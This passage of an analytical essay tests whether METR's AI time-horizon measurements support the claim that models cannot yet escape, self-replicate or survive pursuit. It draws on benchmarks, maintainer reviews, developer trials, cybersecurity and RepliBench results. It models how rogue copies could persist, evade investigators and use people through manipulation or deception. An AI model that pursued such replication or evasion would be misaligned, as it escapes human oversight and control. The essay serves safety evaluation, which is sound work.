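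Repetition has a similar effect, but it helps an agent that can move from target to target much more than one that faces a single strong barrier. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). But Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs at the same task mostly end the same way. In the extreme case, a 5% average would mean that the model always succeeds at one task in twenty and never at the others. Fifty attempts at one randomly chosen target would then still have only a 5% chance of success, while 50 attempts at different randomly chosen targets would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

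Failures can also attract attention. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the whole operation. On each attempt, the agent has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 4.75% chance of failing and being exposed; otherwise it can try again. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of succeeding before it is exposed is 5/9.75, or about 51%. The outcome depends heavily on how often failures have consequences, and METR's suites provide almost no data for estimating that.

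A model can also get around technical obstacles by using people. Kinniment and colleagues counted manipulation, deception and paying humans to commit crimes among the crude methods that could do serious harm if enough copies used them. Someone who believes they work for an ordinary employer could supply the skill or patience that the model lacks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that it had not assessed the model's persuasive abilities, which it mentioned as a separate kind of risk. But persuasion could also contribute to replication, and if it can replace technical skill, a low software time horizon rules out less than it appears to.

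Relying on people also has drawbacks, since they can make mistakes, ask questions or go to the police. How much an AI would gain from it on balance is an empirical question that programming tasks cannot answer.

### How good an engineer would it have to be?

The researchers in the 2024 debate disagreed about how much skill escape, replication and resource acquisition require. One, who was sceptical of the threat, called replication a low bar because obtaining computing power involves tasks that most people could do. Another guessed that an AI would need to be a decent software engineer, though not an outstanding one, and the sceptic conceded that this was probably right. One co-author of METR's later write-up thought that many parts would be challenging and that avoiding shutdown might take some security skill, but that none of it required superhuman ability. The co-author also thought that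 rogue AIs of about human ability could be difficult to eliminate completely, even with a concerted global effort.

The sceptic's main objection was that such AIs would not matter much. They would live at the fringes of society and face constant efforts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models with far less computing power, and growing would make them easier to detect. The sceptic worried more about the millions of other AIs that companies would deliberately give sensitive work. On this view, replication had entered the discussion mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracked other dangers, and people had come to mistake it for a danger in its own right.

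The participant who had guessed at a decent engineer agreed that replication was not a very compelling threat by itself, but argued that it matters as a threshold. An AI probably cannot do much other direct harm until it can sustain itself. Once it can, it may need only moderate skill at improving itself before the situation becomes alarming. Rogue AIs could also make it harder for governments and companies to slow AI development, because the rogue AIs would not slow down with everyone else.

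Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous a surviving AI would be. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm, but that a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. It adds that such a model would very likely be small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors. An AI may need much less skill to persist than to threaten a takeover, so even if METR is wrong that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would be unable to replicate, it could still be right that the agent would pose little risk of takeover.

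If a decent engineer's skill is enough, it is useful to know a decent engineer's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of the professionals whose attempts they had used to time their tasks. They expected around eight hours, because the professionals could spend up to that long on a task. The calculation they used for AI models gave about an hour and a half. They considered this artificially low because their payment scheme had encouraged people to give up early on difficult tasks.

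Even allowing for that, the result shows how poorly time horizons convert into levels of human skill. Models' horizons passed an hour and a half during 2025, yet METR was surely right that the models could not replace those professionals. The same engineers who fail half of METR's 90-minute tasks under test conditions can hold a job for years, because in a job they can learn about the project, ask colleagues and come back to a problem the next day. An AI with the same horizon may have none of those advantages. So even if everyone accepted that replication takes a decent engineer, an evaluator still would not know whether the dangerous horizon is two hours, 20 hours or 200.

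Kwa and colleagues singled out a time horizon of one month of work, or about 167 hours. They chose it partly because Richard Ngo had earlier argued that an AI able to outdo most experts given a month would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They said they could not rule out that an AI with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, could cause catastrophic harm. Their concern about that horizon does not show that AIs with shorter ones are safe.

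### Work that many copies can share

A time horizon measures serial labour, in which one step must be finished before another can start. If people could easily divide the work up, as with the thousand mathematics problems mentioned earlier, METR does not count it as a long task, however many total hours it takes.

This is the right choice for measuring how well a model can sustain a line of work, but it means that a horizon sets no limit on how much a population of agents can do. Suppose an operation consists of 10,000 unconnected jobs, each of which would take a person an hour. One person would need about five years of full-time work to do them all, yet an agent with a one-hour horizon could be expected to complete about half of them. If the operation only has to bring in money, half may be enough. For this reason, Kinniment and colleagues warned that once an AI can replicate, evaluators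 have to consider what it might do with thousands or millions of copies and years of running time.

The earlier calculation, in which a 1% daily risk left a 37% chance of lasting 100 days, was for a single operation. A population of copies can last even if no copy is very reliable, as long as each one makes more than one successor on average before it is shut down. Suppose, using invented rates, that copies last ten days on average and make a new copy every eight days on average, with both events happening at random. In the standard model of such a process, the chance that one copy's line eventually dies out is the death rate divided by the birth rate, 0.1/0.125, or 80%. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all their lines die out is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

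The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that copies fail independently. Copies of one model share its habits and blind spots, and models' consistent results on repeated runs suggest that the copies would often fail in the same places. An investigator who learns to recognise one copy may be able to recognise all of them, and a provider that closes one route closes it to every copy. Growth also makes a population more visible, as the sceptic in the debate observed. If one discovery can end the population, reliability over long periods becomes important again, now for the population as a whole.

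Some of the work is also harder to divide among copies. Someone has to decide which jobs to do, assign them, combine the results and notice when the plan has stopped working. This coordination may itself be a long task in METR's sense, and a model that is poor at long tasks may be poor at directing its copies. Alternatively, a simple fixed routine that a person could write once and the copies could follow might be enough. The suites provide no evidence either way, because none of their tasks requires an agent to work with other agents.

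## How much worse do AI agents do when the work is messier than the benchmark?

METR's safety argument assumes that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. One likely cause is that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. It can involve unclear goals, changing surroundings, opponents and irreversible mistakes. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this messiness within METR's own task suite. METR later studied ordinary software projects, looking at both the code agents write and the help AI gives programmers.

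### How METR scored messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors that might make real tasks harder than METR's and that seemed likely to affect AI agents. Two METR contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. The seconds-long SWAA tasks did not get scores.

The table shortens METR's definitions and applies them to two cases. The first is a typical benchmark task, in which an agent fixes a bug in an unfamiliar program and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The second is a generic replication attempt, in which an AI has to pay for computers and keep copies of itself running while investigators try to shut it down. The writer, not METR, rated the two cases.

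| Factor | What counts | Repairing a fault | Replication under pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task represents a complete piece of real work, or comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified | Yes | Yes |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot easily replace | No | Yes |
| Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily get back to the starting state | No | Yes |
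| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work | No | Yes |
| Changing surroundings | Things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing | No | Yes |
| Unclear causes | The agent has trouble telling whether its own actions caused an effect | No | Yes |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program alone cannot decide the score | No | Doubtful |
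| Implicit requirements | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | No | Doubtful |
| Unstated scoring | Missing information about the scoring leaves the agent unsure what to do | No | Yes |
| Exploited weaknesses | Other agents or programs take advantage of poor choices | No | Yes |
| No means of checking | The task gives the agent no way to check its answer or score midway | Yes | Yes |
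| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others, or manage several live processes at once | No | Yes |
| Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or make itself a new tool | No | Yes |
| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | No | No |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it could not have known beforehand | Yes | Yes |
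| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | No | Yes |

The repair task scores 3, while the replication attempt scores 13, or up to 15 if the two doubtful factors count. Those two are doubtful because they concern how a grader judges a task, and nobody grades a replication attempt.

How messy replication is depends a great deal on how hard anyone tries to stop the AI. If nobody were looking for it, no opponent would exploit its errors, it would be less likely to make a fatal one, and it would not have to guess what might attract attention or whether a closed account meant that somebody had found it. Without those four factors, the score would be 9.

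The score also weights every factor equally. A task gets one point for involving an intelligent opponent and one point for coming from real life, though the opponent is surely the greater obstacle to an AI that has to survive.

### The effect on success rates

The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. By the ratings above, even replication without pursuit is slightly outside the range METR tested, and replication under pursuit is far outside it.

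Messy tasks also tend to be long, so a simple comparison of success rates would confuse the two effects. To separate them, Kwa and colleagues used each model's fitted curve to predict its success rate from the time a task takes people. They subtracted this prediction from the observed success rate and compared the difference with the task's messiness score. On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. If the curve predicts 50% for a task of average messiness, an equally long task that is one point messier would have a success rate of about 42%.

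The paper plots the excess success rate as a difference, but elsewhere defines it as that difference divided by the prediction. Under the second definition, one more point would lower a 50% rate to 46% rather than 42%. The 42% reading is more likely because the plot that shows the relationship uses the difference.

Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in agents' success that task length did not explain (R² = 0.251). The rest came from other factors, so an agent can do much better or worse on a particular messy task than the task's messiness score would suggest.

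Agents improved at similar rates on cleaner and messier tasks. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into two groups by messiness, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

Within the range METR tested, messiness seems to delay success without preventing it. Using the slope of 0.82 from the earlier calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a fall in success rate from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task about one and a half times as long. Agents would make up that difference in about four months if horizons double every seven months, or in a little over two if they double every four. These figures are approximate because the slope comes from a later model than those in the messiness analysis, but they suggest that a point or two of messiness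 provides a safety margin of months.

*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, draws a much harsher conclusion from the same data. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are the most realistic. But the messier tasks also take longer, so agents would do worse on them even if messiness made no difference. On the messier tasks that take under an hour, success rose by 40 points, so it must have reached at least 40%.

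Kwa and colleagues note that they chose the messiness factors partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them. The measured penalty is therefore probably too large, which would make the safety margin look larger than it is. The penalty may also be a poor guide to models released much later.

A small experiment also showed that changes that make a task messier for people don't always make it messier for an AI. The original task was to find a fact in the "AR report", stored somewhere in nested folders. In the messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had meaningless names, and the instructions no longer mentioned the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original task, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and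 guessed. When it had no name to search for, it looked more widely.

This was one task and one model, but the change doubled the task's length by METR's measure and made it easier for the agent. If a threat were messy in this way, the time horizon would understate an AI's ability.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on real work from one of METR's own code repositories. They took five issues (requests to fix or improve something), which made six tasks because one issue contained two unrelated jobs. METR did not select issues that a program could grade. The maintainers, who are responsible for the code, graded the solutions as if they were reviewing a colleague's work.

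Contractors' times are available for four of the tasks. Three took a maintainer five minutes each, while the contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers would accept it. The finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long therefore comes from only a few attempts.

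How surprising o1's results are depends on whose times are used to measure task length. o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so it should have solved most five-minute tasks and more than half of 20-minute ones. The maintainers took five minutes on three tasks and 20 minutes on two. o1 averaged more than 0.8 out of 1 on two of the five-minute tasks but scored zero on the third and on both 20-minute tasks. The four tasks that the contractors attempted took them between one and two hours, which makes a mixture of successes and failures much less surprising.

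Witkin takes the difference as evidence that METR's human times are inflated, and that the models' horizons would therefore be inflated too. Witkin also objects that METR paid its contractors by the hour, which gave many of them a reason to work slowly despite the bonuses for speed. METR's recordings partly support this criticism. When its researchers watched 50 attempts, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

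METR replies, in effect, that a horizon describes a newcomer's work. How suitable that standard is depends on the threat. An AI doing research inside an AI developer would replace staff who know the code, so comparing it with newcomers makes it look more useful than it is. The comparison is fairer for an AI setting itself up on unfamiliar machines, because a person in its place would be a newcomer too. If Witkin is right, a 20-hour horizon represents less ability than it appears to, which would make METR's safety conclusion more secure.

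### Code that passes the tests

METR's suites use automatic checks to grade work, a method called algorithmic scoring. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this with human judgement of the whole result. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the original programmers' tests. Its solutions passed all of those tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

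METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, including four that had passed. It judged that none were ready to merge (add to the project) as they stood. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other faults that would make the code hard to read or maintain. One did not do its main job correctly.

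METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution acceptable. That is a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers had spent on each issue on average, so the agent had done useful work. The sample was also very small. Even if half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of the four was.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code for 38% of the tasks, which averaged 1.3 hours. That is close to what its time horizon of about an hour on METR's suite predicts. The overall success rate fell to zero mostly because of problems with testing, documentation and style, which matter much more in projects with hundreds of contributors than in many others.

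METR (2026) made a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, in which automatic tests decide whether a solution is correct. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The changes were small. The original human solutions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier comparison.

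Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with what their own project decided years ago. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points lower than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR had also told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, a fault it had found in 14 of the 15 solutions it reviewed in 2025.

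METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests. It checked 31 failing changes and found good code for only one of 27 issues. The errors in the automatic grading therefore almost all favoured the agents, as they must if METR is to treat the scores as an upper limit.

The maintainers' objections ranged from poor style to code that broke other parts of the project or failed to solve the problem. The number of acceptable changes hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many of Opus 4's failures were less serious, because its code passed the tests and was only badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in how well its code was written.

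METR did not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thought that better prompting could solve many of the problems. Why the code falls short matters a lot when arguing that a model lacks an ability, even though it matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on the code. If a few more sentences of instruction would remove a fault, the model already had the ability, and the score was low because the prompt failed to elicit it.

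### Developers with and without AI

The studies so far graded agents that worked alone, whereas METR's 2025 randomised trial measured how AI tools affect the speed of people who already know their projects well. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

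Many of the tasks in the trial took people about an hour, which was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. METR took the issues for its 2025 comparison from the same trial, partly to find out how the trial's result could be consistent with that time horizon. Its explanation was that automatic scores leave out much of what a real project requires. A tool that often gets the main function right may still save no time if a developer has to spend 26 minutes repairing the code, and more time explaining the task and checking the answer.

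METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that in this trial AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

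METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so those who expected the most from AI tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

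Suppose, for example, that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 5% for 70% of them and by 60% for the rest. The average saving is 21.5%. If developers keep every task in the second group out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

Other problems were less serious. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and one developer completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR is now changing the design. Its options include shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, but that might make people even less willing to take part.

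The trial is more relevant to automated AI research, where people and AI work together, than to replication. An AI that slows down an expert who knows a project well might still be able to run a server by itself. Developers may have learned which tasks to give agents, so the change between the two trials doesn't show that agents became better at working alone.

### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

In a survey by METR (2026), typical respondents said that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked, and had tripled their speed. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's first trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. That trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with people's memories.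 METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they had that trial in mind.

Better evidence about agents working alone comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered agents they used internally. In its June summary of the findings, METR said agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided their progress was easy to check. These projects included rebuilding an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. METR drew partly on eight open-ended challenge tasks, which are closer to messy work than its usual suite.

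A gap therefore remained in early 2026, but the evidence does not show whether it had narrowed. The answer also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose an agent's horizon grows from one hour to 40 hours on clean tasks, and from six minutes to four hours on messy ones. The difference has grown from 54 minutes to 36 hours, but the horizon on messy tasks is still a tenth of that on clean ones. By either measure, the agent's horizon on messy tasks is now 40 times as long, and that improvement matters more for a safety judgement than the gap does.

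In the SWE-bench study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. This would mean the gap was growing, but METR called the evidence weak. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster. The study includes no models released after September 2025, and the messiness analysis ends with models from early 2025.

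There are reasons to expect the gap to last. Developers train their models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, and one of the original paper's main authors argued in a note for METR that any automatically graded test resembles this training. An evaluator would have to create more realistic tasks than developers use to avoid overestimating practical ability. The gap could still close if AI models learned to judge documentation, style and other qualities well enough for developers to train on their judgments. METR raised this possibility in its 2025 comparison, where it also saw agents make decent but incomplete progress on such qualities.

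### From messy software to real threats

For ordinary software work up to 2025, the evidence supports METR's premise that benchmark scores are a rough upper limit on practical ability. Automatic tests accepted much code that maintainers would have rejected, and almost never rejected code that maintainers would have accepted. The premise is harder to justify for escape or replication.

Many of the faults these studies found in agents' work would not matter to a rogue agent, which needs working code but has no need to document it, follow a project's formatting rules or satisfy a reviewer. Judged only on whether its code worked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on real issues as its time horizon predicted. The gap between benchmark and real-world performance provides a margin of safety against replication only to the extent that it came from broken code rather than style.

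METR's data also cover too narrow a range of messiness. No task in its suite scored above 8, and the replication attempt in the table scores at least 13. Suppose an agent would succeed half the time at an equally long task of average messiness (3.2). Extending METR's straight line to 13 gives a success rate of minus 29%, which is impossible, so the line has to bend somewhere. If each point instead reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, the rate is about 4%. If 8.1% is a share of the predicted rate, as in the paper's other definition, the rate is about 10%. The difference between 4% and 10% is large for an AI that can try many times, and METR's data cannot show which formula is right, or whether any of them applies to tasks this messy.

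Agents would plausibly do worse under pursuit, since METR found them weak at stealth and at understanding adversaries, abilities that the suite hardly tests. But people also do worse under pursuit, and a time horizon compares AI with people. If pursuit makes a job take a person five times as long, METR's measure already counts it as a harder task. The horizon remains an upper limit only if pursuit hurts the agent at least as much as this extra length implies. In the experiment with the renamed files, though, the added mess slowed people down and helped the AI.

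An average gap in performance between messier and cleaner tasks would not be enough to support the inability argument, which fails if even one low-scoring agent can do what the threat requires. Messiness scores also explained only a quarter of the variation in performance that task length did not. To test the premise properly, METR would need to use tasks with live opponents and lasting losses, and measure how long people take to do them.

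## Do other tests, including direct tests of the threats, agree with time horizons?

METR's suites contain almost no live opponents or lasting losses, but other researchers have tested agents at attacking networks, running businesses and copying themselves. If a time horizon tracks a general ability, models that rank high on it should also rank high on these tests. For the inability argument to hold, the levels must match as well as the rankings. An agent whose software horizon is well below the supposed danger point should also perform well below a dangerous level in direct tests of the threat.

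### One ability or many?

*Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median is 0.68.

Similarly, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which Charles Spearman explained by a general factor, g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this idea to AI and points out that general intelligence in this sense refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities.

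Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* searches for such a factor using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. Epoch AI filled gaps in its data with scores from similar models, which may have exaggerated the common pattern.

Much of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two tests rank six models, two from each of three generations. Both tests rank newer generations above older ones, but they put the two models within each generation in opposite orders. One test ranks the models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Each rank differs by one, so the squared differences add up to 6, and the standard formula for rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 6)/(6 × 35), or 0.83. That is higher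 than Epoch AI's median correlation.

Time horizons are especially prone to this effect because METR's measurements go back to GPT-2. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cites them as an example of a benchmark on which current models differ, even though benchmark scores are highly correlated overall.

The way people build benchmarks may add to the agreement. According to a METR note by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, METR staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. *General capability* argues that because benchmarks depend on the models of their time in this way, the 2024 acceleration in both time horizons and Epoch AI's combined index could be a shared measurement artefact.

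Even if software horizons correlated perfectly with horizons on threat tasks, the correlation would not establish how long the threat-task horizons are. If every model's horizon at evading investigators were one-fiftieth of its software horizon, a model with a 20-hour software horizon would have an evasion horizon of 24 minutes. If every model's evasion horizon were instead 50 times its software horizon, the same model's would be 1,000 hours. The rank correlation is 1 in both cases, but METR's safety conclusion would be sound in the first and badly wrong in the second.

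Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the common factor. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent explanation in a second component, which was high for models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. These were mostly Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding.

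Other researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three with another that found only one, and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities.

Two later results also support the view that AI models have separate abilities. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on an index of coding agents. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently agents learn the rules of games they have never played, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

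The other result concerns persuasion, which could help a rogue AI but which METR's suites don't test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far conversations with AI models changed people's political views. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that larger models were more persuasive, but that small models trained specifically to persuade could rival much larger ones. A developer, or a thief with a stolen model, could therefore make a model more persuasive without changing its software time horizon much.

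### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to measure horizons in other fields, which allows a direct comparison of levels. On scientific questions, competition mathematics, competitive programming and software, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was typical of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months.

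Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, or only a minute or two. They grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind, since a fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months each. If the lag has stayed the same, computer-use horizons in early 2027 will match the software horizons of early 2025.

The cause of the gap is uncertain. On OSWorld, where agents work from screenshots, the benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicks probably aren't the whole explanation.

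An AI trying to replicate might have to use websites designed for people, and in 2023 METR's agents often failed to open accounts on them. If agents are still much worse at this than at programming, their software horizons overstate their ability to replicate, which strengthens METR's conclusion. Other weaknesses matter less for replication. The note for METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, but an AI running on a rented server doesn't need to do physical tasks like this.

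METR's time horizons for other fields are less reliable than those for its own suite. For several benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it assumed that success declines with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, where doubling the length divides the odds of success by about 1.82. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people two minutes and a model solves 90% of them. Under that assumption, the model's horizon is 25 minutes. If each doubling instead divided the odds by 3.3, the horizon would be seven minutes.

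In some fields, how long a task takes people may be the wrong measure of its difficulty. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. METR could not explain the SWE-Lancer result. It also warned that benchmarks mostly cover work that AI is relatively good at and omit most of the skills used in management and nursing.

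### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is closer to the threats, since an AI might have to get past computer security to escape or obtain computing power. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks. AISI has used its own private tasks, most recently in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a third set of estimates, from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison.

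| Study | Models | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best models in June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, trends report | Best models in mid-2025 | 50% | Over an hour | About 8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 update | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

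Time horizons for cybersecurity tasks have grown at about the same rate as those for software tasks, for which AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024. The lengths of the horizons agree less well. In the middle of 2025, Peters's and AISI's cybersecurity horizons differed by a factor of at least ten. Peters's horizons were also much shorter than METR's, and Peters later acknowledged that the estimates of human time could be a large part of the reason. Peters also gave the models only one attempt at each task, a limitation described in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025).

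The newer figures are closer to METR's, though still somewhat lower. Claude Opus 4.6 had a cybersecurity horizon of about three hours, while METR had measured 4 hours 49 minutes on software for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Part of the difference may come from token limits. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per attempt, while METR had found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max benefited from up to about five million. AISI set its limit at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understates what models can do.

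Two models then exceeded AISI's trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. AISI also tested agents on simulated company networks, which require longer plans. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of these networks in six out of ten attempts. It also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had solved before, in three out of ten.

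The agent started with access to these networks, and no active defenders responded to its mistakes. AISI therefore said the results do not show how well models would do against defended systems. In both respects, the tests were easier than a real attack on a guarded developer.

### Direct tests of replication

METR's 2023 tests fit the time horizons well. Agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of 12 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so if horizons doubled every seven months, the best models of early 2023 would have had horizons of five or six minutes. This is weak confirmation, though, because those models would have failed almost any demanding test of autonomy.

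RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built at AISI, gives a better comparison because it covers several generations of models. Its tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI later tracked progress on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

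Performance on software tasks rose over much the same period. In late 2023, the best models completed less than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take people at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Both sets of tests therefore support the idea that models get better at software and at the components of replication together. Models could do most of these simplified replication tasks when the best software horizons were only about two hours.

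It is much less clear how close that was to real replication. An AI would have to complete several stages in sequence without being caught, so its average score matters less than its weakest stage. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of two stages and a 30% chance for each of two others. Its average success rate is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7%. If its chances were 90%, 90%, 60% and zero, the average would still be 60%, but it could not replicate.

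AISI found this kind of unevenness. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto that computing power and keep access to it. This is encouraging for METR's argument, because setting up software on new machines is one of the abilities its suites test well. Models did best at the stages that depend most on outside services, which seems surprising given their poor results at visual computer use. Simplified tasks, or ways of using a service without a visual interface, could explain the difference.

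Agents copied models onto poorly defended machines in Air and colleagues' 2026 tests, so the late stages may not have been a barrier for long.

RepliBench scores could overstate or understate models' ability to replicate. The tasks are simpler than the real actions, and even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in practice, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. But AISI often could not train the models further for its tests and said it might be underestimating the most they can do. A thief with a copy of the weights could train the model further. The scores also don't measure whether models would try to replicate. By the time of its trends report, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

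### Weeks of programming

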